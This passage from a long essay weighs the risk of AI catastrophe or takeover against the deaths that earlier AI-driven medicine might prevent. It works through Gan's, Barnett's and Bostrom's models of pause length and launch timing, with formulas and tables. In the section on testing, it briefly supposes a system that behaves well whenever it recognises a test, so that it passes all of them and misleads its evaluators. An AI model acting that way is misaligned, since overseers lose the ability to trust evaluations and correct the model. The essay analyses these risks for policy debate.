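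The people who want to slow down also disagree about what one year can do. Lifland does not believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Larsen and Dean say the year their proposal would gain is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover", and they would use it to put a more durable policy in place. A year that made a longer delay possible could be valuable even if researchers learned little during it. Gan's formula leaves out this benefit because it includes only what researchers learn.

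Gan finds that some forms of delay would raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieved nothing. In that case, reserving fixed minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer with each dangerous model. Requiring companies to do their research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because this slows them most near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

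Even a 12-month pause at the very start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the lab's compute would keep growing during the pause and the lab would then pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. But this assumes that a given advance is equally risky however quickly the lab makes it. If sudden jumps are more dangerous, the same pause could do harm.

### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

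The most useful evidence would show whether safety knowledge carries over from one model to the next. Researchers could develop a technique on one model, apply it unchanged to a much stronger successor, and measure how much of its effect remains. Having to start almost from scratch with every generation would support Barnett, but if most techniques kept working, an early pause would look much better. Success across one generation would still leave some doubt about whether the techniques would work after a jump to superintelligence.

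Governments could also learn from small trials. The AI Futures Project recommends piloting a requirement that companies devote between 5 and 20 percent of their compute to safety research. Under Gan's assumptions, going from 5 to 20 percent would make safety knowledge grow one and a half times as fast. Researchers can't observe that growth directly, but they could check whether companies that devoted more compute to safety found and fixed serious faults faster, using tests the companies had not trained their models to pass.

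Even a clear improvement on such tests would not establish the rate of safety progress the break-even rule requires, because a technique might eliminate nine tenths of the misbehaviour researchers can detect and leave the most dangerous tenth untouched. Westover wants people to develop a science of risk assessment for this reason, but he would slow AI development before it exists.

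## Deaths from disease and ageing that earlier AI might prevent

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, as Bostrom notes in his 2026 paper. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths, delaying it by a year to make it safer would also mean that people die whom it could have saved.

### The accelerationist argument

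People who want AI to arrive sooner, often called accelerationists, argue that delay would let people die whom earlier treatments could have saved. They reason that most people die of things that good enough medicine could prevent, that advanced AI would develop that medicine much sooner than human researchers could alone, and that a later launch would mean later treatments.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the argument most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling the preventable deaths "a form of murder". Barnett (2026) argues more carefully in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He notes that nearly every story in which AI kills everyone assumes an extraordinarily capable AI, for instance one that can quickly invent advanced nanotechnology. Such an AI could presumably also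 cure ageing, so anyone who takes the danger seriously should take the medical benefits seriously too. This is a good point about what AI could eventually do, but it is weaker support for expecting cures soon, because new treatments would need clinical trials and an attack would not.

Many people who want to slow down accept that some people would die as a result. Some expect AI to supply hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers, compared with the tens of thousands the world has now, and think it might bring a cure for cancer forward from 2200 to 2040. A few have written about elderly or dying relatives who might lose their last chance of survival because of a delay. They still favour caution because they think the risk of an irreversible catastrophe is too high. So the two sides mostly disagree about how many people would die because of a delay and how much safety it would gain.

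### What people die of

Most people who die each year are over 70, according to Kuruc and Manley in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*. Old age is by far the greatest risk factor for nearly all heart disease, cancer and degenerative brain disease. *Epidemiological and demographic trends and projections in global health* puts the median age at death worldwide at 76 in 2019 and projects that it will reach 82 by 2050. But about five million children under five also die each year.

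The table gives 2023 estimates of healthy years of life lost, from *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*. This measure adds the years people lose by dying early to those they lose to illness and disability, so a child's death counts for more than an old person's.

| Cause | Healthy years lost in 2023 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer | 1.80 billion | 64% |
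| Infections, malnutrition and conditions of pregnancy and birth | 681 million | 24% |
| Injuries | 316 million | 11% |

New science could do most for people with noncommunicable diseases. Many people who die of infections or in childbirth have conditions doctors already know how to treat, but the treatment is too expensive or too far away. To save them, AI would have to make care cheaper or people richer. As for injuries, Andreessen lists car crashes among the deaths AI could prevent, but a self-driving car can be safe without outperforming humans at nearly all intellectual work.

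### Whose lives a delay would cost

Most of the people who die during the year of delay would have died anyway. Suppose launching advanced AI in 2030 would lead to a cure for some disease in 2038. A patient who dies of it in 2031 dies whether or not developers postpone the launch by a year. With the delay, the cure arrives in 2039, and patients it would have saved in 2038 die. Kuruc and Manley write about such people, who die on the cusp of a new treatment, and say that nobody can tell whether they will be us, our children or our grandchildren.

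In practice, treatments would arrive gradually. Suppose they prevent 20 percent of deaths in the fifth year after launch, 40 percent in the sixth and 60 percent from the seventh onwards. Launching a year later shifts this whole sequence back by a year, so the share of deaths prevented is 20 percentage points lower in each of those three years and unchanged after that. The total loss is 60 percent of one year's deaths, or about 37 million people.

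The loss would also be 37 million if the treatments took thirty years to reach the same level, provided the number of deaths a year stayed about the same. Slow medical progress after the launch therefore does not reduce the total loss from a delay, but it does mean that more of the people who miss out are young today or not yet born.

### How soon treatments could follow

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the most detailed case for quick cures. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and does everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing robots or people to carry them out. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living cells. Scientists could have made many of these discoveries sooner. They had known about CRISPR,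 a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

Amodei thinks AI could speed up biological discoveries at least tenfold and fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He thinks cancer deaths might fall by 95 percent or more, and the human lifespan might double to about 150 years. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments have to build on earlier ones.

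New drugs also have to go through trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives typical lengths from the US drug regulator, the FDA: several months for phase 1, which tests safety and dose, up to two years for phase 2, and one to four years for phase 3, which tests whether the drug works better than the alternatives. Together the three phases take from under two years to almost seven, and the FDA then has to review the results. Amodei thinks the whole process could take about a year for a drug that works very well. In his view, trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months.

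Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he is confusing a drug's chance of success with the time it takes to find out whether it works. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on rats with their ovaries removed, and the results predict the effects in people so well that about 84 percent of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 58 percent across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare even among high-risk patients, so a phase 3 trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

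But the size of such a trial depends heavily on how well the drug works. By the standard formula, researchers need to see about 330 fractures to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect of a drug that prevents 30 percent of fractures. If the drug prevents 90 percent, they need fewer than ten. A drug that nearly eliminated fractures could therefore be shown to work in a much smaller trial, as Amodei expects, although finding rare side effects would still take many patients.

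Ageing is harder, and Teslo calls it the most extreme case. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If someone started taking a drug that halved the speed of ageing, her risk of dying would be only about 4 percent lower after one year than without the drug, and about 35 percent lower after ten. Even an excellent drug would therefore look weak for years, though one that reversed ageing would show its effect sooner.

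Researchers could avoid much of this wait if they could reliably measure ageing in the body instead of counting deaths. Amodei considers such a measure perhaps the most important thing needed. But regulators would have to accept it, and Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get them to accept bone density as a substitute for fractures. Scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process delayed that effort more than any gap in the science.

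AI might eventually predict a drug's effects so well that regulators would ask for less testing in people. Teslo doubts this can happen soon, because today's systems learn mostly from cells in dishes and from animals, which are poor guides to human biology. The systems would need data from people to make much better predictions, and that data comes from trials.

Once a drug works, companies still have to make and deliver it. Barnett notes that no amount of medical research spending in 1925 would have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners also required other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. General-purpose AI could speed up manufacturing and delivery by planning production, training workers and designing robots. Amodei thinks medicine has a better record than most technologies of reaching people once it works, but he admits that whether infectious diseases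 disappear everywhere depends on poverty and inequality.

### The record of AI-designed drugs

Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that few drugs designed with AI have reached clinical trials. Those that have tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1, but the advantage may not last into later phases. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial.

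As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Approval would show that such methods can produce a useful medicine, but psoriasis is not among the diseases that cause most deaths.

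This record is weak evidence about advanced AI in either direction. Drugs now in late trials came from the much less capable tools of several years ago, which helped with one or two steps of the research. Amodei's forecast is about AI that carries out the whole research process. The record does show that better design software has not yet removed the wait for trials.

### Getting the medicine without the launch

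Delay would cause fewer deaths if other methods can produce the same treatments. Fortune (2023) responded to Andreessen's manifesto by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine. A reader of Barnett's essay similarly argued that most of AI's scientific advances so far have come from specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while most of the worry is about large language models. Developers could in theory speed up work on specialised systems and slow down work on large language models.

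Barnett replied that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He does not think better medical AI alone would reverse ageing, cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease. He considers the danger inseparable from the usefulness, because the agents that people fear are the ones that would speed up technology most.

He is probably right that AlphaFold and its successors cannot do all of this work, since so much of the delay comes from trials, factories and hospitals. But a pause on more capable models would not remove existing ones. Under the first of the AI Futures Project's proposals, AI companies would use all their computing power to serve customers, who could include drug companies and hospitals. The only lives lost to the pause would then be the extra ones that more advanced AI could have saved. Specialised systems can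 also be dangerous, since one that was very good at designing viral genomes could cause a catastrophe.

Governments could also shorten the wait between discovery and treatment. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and researchers have notified the regulator. People in the industry have told Teslo that trial sites there can start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as in the United States, where the FDA also reviews the plans. She would like the United States to adopt a similar system and to accept more early measurements as substitutes for outcomes that are slow to appear, such as fractures or death.

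Faster trials also attract money. Teslo cites a 2015 study estimating that bringing a new treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent. It also found that blood cancers, for which the FDA usually accepts early measurements, attracted 112 percent more private research money than solid tumours. If AI designs better drugs but trials stay slow, she expects investors to favour diseases whose trials give quick results and to keep neglecting ageing.

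Ageing research also gets little public money. Kuruc and Manley report that in 2022 the part of the US National Institutes of Health that studies the biology of ageing received $390 million of the agency's $45 billion budget, or less than 1 percent. Some leads are promising. The drug rapamycin extends the healthy life of mice by about 25 percent, and the FDA has approved a trial of the diabetes drug metformin against ageing itself. But Kuruc and Manley say the field is too young for anyone to judge how hard it will be to find treatments. In a survey of experts, fewer than half agreed even moderately that they understood the basic mechanisms of ageing well.

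A reform that brought treatments to patients a year sooner after their discovery would offset the delay to treatments from launching AI a year later. An accelerationist can fairly reply that governments could both reform trials and launch AI early, which would save more lives than doing either alone. Even with the reforms, a delay would mean some deaths that an earlier launch could have prevented. But the reforms carry no risk of killing everyone comparable to that of launching AI early, so they are a good place to start for anyone who wants to save these lives.

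### Barnett's test

In an online debate about pausing AI, Barnett compared the deaths during a pause with the lives it might save. He supposed that AI has a 2 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 63 million people die each year, and he expected this to rise to around 74 million by 2035, so he used an average of 68 million. At that rate, about 680 million people, or 8.3 percent of the world's population, would die during the pause. For people alive today, that is a large loss compared with the benefit of lowering the risk by one percentage point.

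Barnett added that a two-year pause would fail the test even if it halved the risk. By the same arithmetic, though, a one-year pause that halved the risk would just pass. The table assumes a world population of 8.2 billion and counts every death during the pause as one that AI would have prevented.

| Length of pause | Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved | Deaths during the pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
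| 10 years | 1 point | 82 million | 680 million |
| 2 years | 1 point | 82 million | about 125 million |
| 1 year | 1 point | 82 million | about 62 million |
| 1 year | 10 points | 820 million | about 62 million |

A year's delay therefore has to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many people alive today as would die because of the delay. Barnett's opponent in the debate accepted a threshold of around one percentage point a year for anyone who gives no weight to future people, but he still favoured a pause because he expected each year of it to lower the risk by considerably more.

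In his 2026 essay, Barnett says he would clearly accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk by ten points but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both cases are far from the threshold, so people could agree with him on both and still disagree about most realistic proposals. He also writes that nearly a billion people would die during the ten years, well above the 680 million in his earlier calculation.

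The rate of safety progress decides most cases in between. If five years of work halved a 20 percent risk, each year would lower it by two points on average and easily pass. If five years removed only a hundredth of that risk, each would lower it by 0.04 points and fail badly. The starting risk matters too, but at the rate Gan assumes, a one-year pause would cut even a 2 percent risk to about 0.7 percent, which is enough to pass. Barnett thinks the risk is very low. He has doubts about delay because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer as people used them widely and fixed the faults they found, and he expects the same of AI. This works for faults that people survive, but not for one that kills everyone.

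The test also probably overstates the number of deaths that delay would cause, because it assumes that AI would prevent every death. Suppose instead that the treatments would eventually prevent 60 percent of deaths, that existing AI and ordinary research could deliver half of this benefit on the same schedule, and that the launch has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A year's delay would then lead to 62 million × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 17 million, additional deaths. To offset these deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points.

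Counting lives also ignores how many years each person loses. Barnett treats the deaths alike because, if AI could keep everyone healthy for centuries, an 80-year-old who died just before the treatments arrived would lose about as many years as a child would. But if the treatments gave a typical patient ten more years, and a catastrophe would take forty years from the average person, the threshold would fall to a quarter of its value. Bostrom's model of the best launch date for people alive today therefore compares life expectancies instead of numbers of deaths.

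Barnett leaves future generations out of the calculation because he distrusts predictions about the distant future and thinks AI might carry on civilisation without us.

### Killing and failing to save

Andreessen claims that delaying AI amounts to murder, which is a stronger claim than that more people would die. Critics reply that killing people is different from failing to speed up a cure. If a scientist retires a year before she would have discovered a cure, nobody blames her for the patients who die that year. But the owners of a factory that releases a carcinogen are responsible for the cancers it causes.

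Barnett answers that retiring is different from forcing others to stop. He thinks a government that forbids companies to speed up medicine with AI harms patients, just as someone would harm a patient by holding a gun to the surgeon's head to prevent an operation. He says he would still die, whatever people called the ban.

The comparison with the surgeon leaves out why the government would intervene. If the operation might also kill everyone else in the hospital, stopping it could be right even though the patient would die. Regulators already keep new drugs from patients until trials are complete, knowing that some people the drugs could have saved will die, and few people call this murder. The comparison also doesn't apply to a company that postpones its own launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, because nobody is forcing it to stop.

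If killing is worse than failing to save, there is more reason for caution, because a developer whose AI kills people has harmed them, whereas one who waits has only failed to help. A delay could then be justified even if it lowered the risk by less than 0.75 percentage points. Accelerationists would do better to stop calling delay murder and argue that a death matters equally whatever its cause, which is all that Barnett's arithmetic requires.

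Kuruc and Manley give some reason to distrust the feeling that deaths from ageing matter less. They describe omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. The bias is strongest when the harm seems part of the normal course of things, as ageing does. They accept that killing may be morally different from letting die, but argue that the difference cannot depend on whether a death seems normal. They point out that people would go to great lengths to cure a strange new virus that made everyone age twenty years sooner.

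## Bostrom's model of the best launch date for people alive today

Barnett's test counts deaths, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* Bostrom looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the longest expected lives. Later versions of his model also consider how good those lives are. He leaves out future generations and any ideas most educated people would find outlandish, such as that the world is a simulation.

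Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, to which some writers compare it. Someone with severe heart disease has only a small chance of dying on any given day, but the chances add up, and without surgery she may have only months left. Surgery might kill her at once or give her many more years. She could also wait for a more skilful surgeon if she thinks she will live that long.

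### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, since life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's annual risk of dying at about 0.07 percent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. He considers this estimate conservative, because AI might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill healthy young people.

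A failed launch kills everyone at once. If the launch risk is *p*, launching gives the average person (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below 97.1 percent.

This does not make a risk of 97 percent acceptable. At that risk, everyone would trade 40 years of life for a 97 percent chance of immediate death and a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years. The trade yields an average of 42 years, slightly more than 40, but hardly anyone would want to make it. One reader pointed out that killing 97 percent of people for certain, so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, would produce the same average. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable based on this calculation. The calculation ignores how the years are distributed among people, and it assumes that an extra year is worth as much to someone who already has a thousand.

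The calculation also leaves out the option of launching later. At a launch risk of 90 percent, an immediate launch gives people 140 expected years, far more than 40. But if a year's work would halve the risk, waiting a year would give them about 750.

The threshold also depends on how much a successful launch would lengthen lives. If it raised the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to treat, any launch risk above 33 percent would shorten people's lives on average.

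### Choosing a date

Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly hazard of dying is constant at *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 percent, before the launch and at *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. Launch risk starts at *p*₀ and falls exponentially at the rate *r*. If safety work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). If *g* is 10 percent, *r* is about 0.105.

The expected number of remaining years, if the launch happens after *t* years, is

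*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

One can find the best date by asking what a little more waiting does, measured per year:

- A fraction *m*₀ of people die, and each of them loses (1 − *p*) / *m*₁ expected years.
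- The chance of a successful launch rises by *r* × *p*, which is worth *r* × *p* / *m*₁ years to each person.
- Everyone who survives has also lived through the wait itself, which is worth one year.

Waiting therefore pays while

*r* × *p* / *m*₁ + 1 > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) / *m*₁.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and solving for *p* gives the break-even launch risk:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

This is almost the same as Binder's rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), with each person's hazard of dying in place of the hazard to humanity. The results differ greatly because a person is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct. With safety progress of about 10 percent a year, someone who cares only about humanity's survival and puts the background hazard at 0.1 percent should wait until launch risk falls to about 1 percent. In Bostrom's model, people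 alive today should launch when that risk falls to 19 percent.

If safety work achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the formula gives 97.1 percent again. The table shows the break-even risk at other rates of progress, and how long to wait at each of three starting levels of risk. Bostrom's tables don't include rates of 5 and 20 percent, so those rows were calculated from the formula.

| Risk removed per year | Break-even risk | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 80% |
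| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best launch date is latest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. Very fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to launch, while very slow progress lowers it too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. If safety work cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, despite the 50 percent chance of killing everyone, because waiting a year would lower the risk by only half a percentage point while 2.5 percent of people died.

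The seemingly arbitrary figure of 1,400 years has almost no effect on the break-even risk. If people lived forever after a successful launch, *m*₁ would be zero and the break-even risk at 10 percent progress would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. A longer life after the launch increases the loss from dying while waiting and the value of a safer launch in the same proportion. A delay before treatments arrive also has little effect. If mortality stayed at its old level for ten years after the launch and then dropped, the break-even risk would be 18.5 percent.

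The answer does change if the benefit is small. If a successful launch extended average remaining life to only 60 years, the break-even risk would be about 6 percent.

### What one year does

Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A single year's wait then has these effects on the average person's expected years:

| Launch risk now | If launched now | If launched in a year | Change |
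| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 700 | 752 | +52 |
| 20% | 1,120 | 1,120.6 | +0.6 |
| 5% | 1,330 | 1,305 | −25 |

In the first row, the risk falls from 50 to 45 percent, and 97.5 percent of people are still alive to benefit. That gives 0.975 × 0.55 × 1,400, or 751 years, plus the year spent waiting. In the last row, the risk falls by only half a percentage point. That adds an average of seven years per person, whereas the deaths during the wait subtract about 33.

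If launching today would carry a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, the best plan in Bostrom's model is to wait 9.4 years, which raises the average remaining lifespan from 700 years to about 910. By then 21 percent of people alive today will have died, and the launch will still have a 19 percent chance of killing the rest. Someone alive today has about a 64 percent chance of living to see a successful launch, compared with 50 percent if it happened at once.

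### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, *ρ*, which changes the break-even risk to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*).

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. A successful launch then multiplies the value of a person's remaining life by less than 2 instead of by 35, so there is less reason to risk a launch. Even if the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 to 44 percent.

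Discounting matters most when safety progress is slow. With safety progress of 1 percent a year and a launch risk of 50 percent, someone who doesn't discount would launch at once, but someone who discounts at 3 percent would wait 29 years.

People's lives might also be better after a launch. Bostrom allows for this by counting quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which weight each year by how good it is. If a year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, waiting postpones the better life as well as risking that people die before it starts. With a 3 percent discount rate and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the break-even risk rises from 15 to 25 percent.

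But it never rises above 34 percent, however good life after the launch might be, because someone with more to gain from a successful launch also gains more from making success more likely.

Discounting can raise the break-even risk instead of lowering it if life is better after the launch, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the improvement. If life after the launch is twice as good and safety progress is 10 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate raises the break-even risk from 19 to 25 percent. If safety progress is 1 percent a year, discounting still lowers the break-even risk.

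The third adjustment is for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, even though it leaves their expected remaining years unchanged. Bostrom therefore supposes that the value of a lifespan grows more slowly than its length. In his middle case, the value of *x* discounted QALYs is proportional to *x*^0.74, which is in line with estimates from health economics. Leaving discounting aside, someone with these preferences would accept the coin flip only if heads multiplied her remaining years by at least about 2.6. She would consider a life of 1,400 years about 14 times as valuable as one of 40.

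The table shows the best plan under each set of assumptions, starting from a launch risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain years of life | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% |
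| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% |

With all three adjustments, the best launch date is close to what it was without them. This is partly a coincidence, since assuming a higher quality of life after the launch or less aversion to risk would make the date earlier again.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that such a calculation captures what people want. He imagines asking the average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects her to dismiss the question as crazy rather than name 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. People might change their minds if they thought about the offer more. But extending a curve from ordinary lifespans to 1,400 years is a guess, and someone who saw little value in living past 120 would be much more cautious than any row of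 the table implies.

### Pausing after the system exists

The calculations so far assume steady safety progress. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, and he also works through eight scenarios with this pattern.

In one scenario, the system already exists. Safety work reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the following five years, and 2 percent a year after that. A launch risk of 50 percent would fall to 35 percent after 3.6 months, 26 percent after 1.3 years and 20 percent after 6.3 years.

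With the assumptions in the last row of the table above, the best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more. Bostrom assumes that progress slows at exactly these points, so the lengths reflect that assumption and aren't literal recommendations. As with Binder's rule, it is usually best to wait until fast progress slows. If the risk starts at 50 percent, waiting that long still leaves a 26 percent chance that the launch kills everyone.

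If the fastest safety progress comes only once the system exists, building it sooner can be worthwhile. In another scenario, developers need five years to build the system, safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year until then, and the launch risk today would be 20 percent. On that schedule, they should pause for 3.6 months at the end and launch at a risk of about 8 percent. If they could build the system immediately, they should do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch at about 10 percent. In the model, almost a tenth of people alive today would die during the four years by which this brings the launch forward, and avoiding those deaths outweighs the extra two percentage points of risk.

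Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Hurrying helps only if developers then pause. Counting plain years of life, people alive today get an average of 1,130 years if developers keep to the five-year schedule and then pause, 1,215 if they hurry and then pause, and 1,120 if they hurry and launch without pausing. A company that has just won a race to build the system may find it hard to pause for more than a year.

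Gan's model leads to almost the opposite advice, which is to pause in the first month of the takeoff. In his scenario the lab keeps using its newest model, so a late pause means living with a very dangerous system for longer. In Bostrom's model, the finished system itself does no harm until someone launches it. The case for a late pause therefore depends on developers being able to contain a system that outperforms them at nearly all intellectual work, while studying it closely enough to make it safer.

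Bostrom allows that the world could become more dangerous around that time, for example because less advanced AI helps people make biological weapons. If everyone's mortality doubled once the system existed, the best pause in the first scenario, starting from a 20 percent risk, would shrink from 1.3 years to about six and a half months.

### Launching when tests go well

A real decision-maker would not know the launch risk. In another version of the model, Bostrom supposes that the risk when the system first exists is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, an average of 50 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its risk at that moment.

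By the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk to 40 percent. The decision-maker's estimate of the risk then falls to about 24 percent if the system passes and rises to about 64 percent if it fails, because a safe system is more likely to pass than a dangerous one. She then decides whether to launch or to keep working until the next test.

In the first scenario above, where the system already exists, this policy leads to an average wait of 1.4 years if the risk was really 1 percent at the start, and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent. Without tests, she would have to choose one date for all seven cases. Testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a similar scenario where safety work stays fast for longer, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because without it she would have to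 wait for years in case the system was one of the dangerous ones. The risk at launch rises by 1.5 percentage points.

The benefits are modest, raising overall expected value by between 0.06 and 3.6 percent. Bostrom attributes this partly to his tests being rare and insensitive. In the first scenario, researchers run only four in the first six years. More frequent tests could help much more, but only if their results depend on how dangerous the system is. A system that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass them all, and the decision-maker would become more confident with each one. Tests also achieve little unless the people in charge act on the results, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

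### If medicine improves before the launch

It makes sense to wait longer if people are less likely to die in the meantime. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that arrives within five years, without any launch, and cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent. A 50-year wait would then mean five years at today's mortality and 45 at roughly a tenth of it, so the total risk of death would be about the same as over nine and a half years now. Researchers would have those 50 years to make the launch safer.

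Bostrom also considers the case where mortality drops to the level he expects after a successful launch. If the system already exists, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 for a starting risk of 50 percent, and from 6.3 years to 18 for a starting risk of 80 percent. Lowering the discount rate from 3 percent to 1.5 percent extends these pauses to about 15 and 34 years. Even with mortality this low, people would still want to launch eventually, because he assumes that life would be twice as good afterwards and that they are impatient for it.

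One reader objected that Bostrom treats such a breakthrough as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The objection has some force, because existing AI and ordinary research might deliver part of the medical benefit on their own. If they do, *m*₀ will fall during the wait and the main results overstate the case for haste. Bostrom considers a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. He doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower mortality quickly, because trials and delivery take a long time.

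### How many people die in a year

The assumed 2.5 percent annual risk of death is a more serious problem. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left. That gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts many of the deaths far too early, because most people's risk is low now and will be much higher when they are old. At that rate, about 205 million people would die in the coming year. By his own count of daily deaths, about 62 million will, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive.

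The cost of waiting for one more year depends on how many people die in that year, so the lower figure belongs in the formula. Bostrom does not make this correction. With *m*₀ at 0.0075 and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the break-even risk is

*p*\* = (0.0075 − 0.0007) / (0.0075 + 0.1054) ≈ 6 percent,

instead of 19 percent. At 5 percent progress it falls from 32 to 12 percent, and at 20 percent progress from 10 to 3 percent.

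Suppose launch risk is 10 percent and a year's work would lower it to 9 percent. Launching now gives people an average of 1,260 years of life. Waiting a year lowers this to about 1,244 under the death rate Bostrom assumes, so launching now is better. At the actual death rate, waiting raises the average to about 1,265, so they should wait.

The corrected result fits Barnett's test, in which a year's delay has to lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. At a launch risk of 6 percent, safety progress of 10 percent a year lowers the risk by 0.6 points. The required reduction is slightly smaller in Bostrom's model because some people who die during the wait would have died in the failed launch anyway, and because the survivors get to live through the year.

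The correction also weakens the case for being swift to harbor. In the example where hurrying raised the average from 1,130 years to 1,215, using the actual death rate removes nearly all of the gain. The best plan would then be to wait a little over six years and launch at a risk of about 6 percent, whether developers built the system at once or took five years to build it.

Someone impatient for a better life has a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on deaths. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, using the actual death rate lowers the break-even risk only from 25 to about 16 percent. So a person who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic but makes this correction could reasonably favour a launch much later than he does, or only somewhat later, depending on how impatient she is and how good she expects life to become.

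An annual death rate of 0.75 percent is too low for longer waits, because the model counts only people alive today, and a larger share of the survivors will die each year as they age. Once that share reached 1.5 percent, the break-even risk at 10 percent progress would be about 12 percent. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent, people alive today should therefore wait longer than the 9.4 years in Bostrom's model, but less than the 20 years it would take for the risk to fall to 6 percent.

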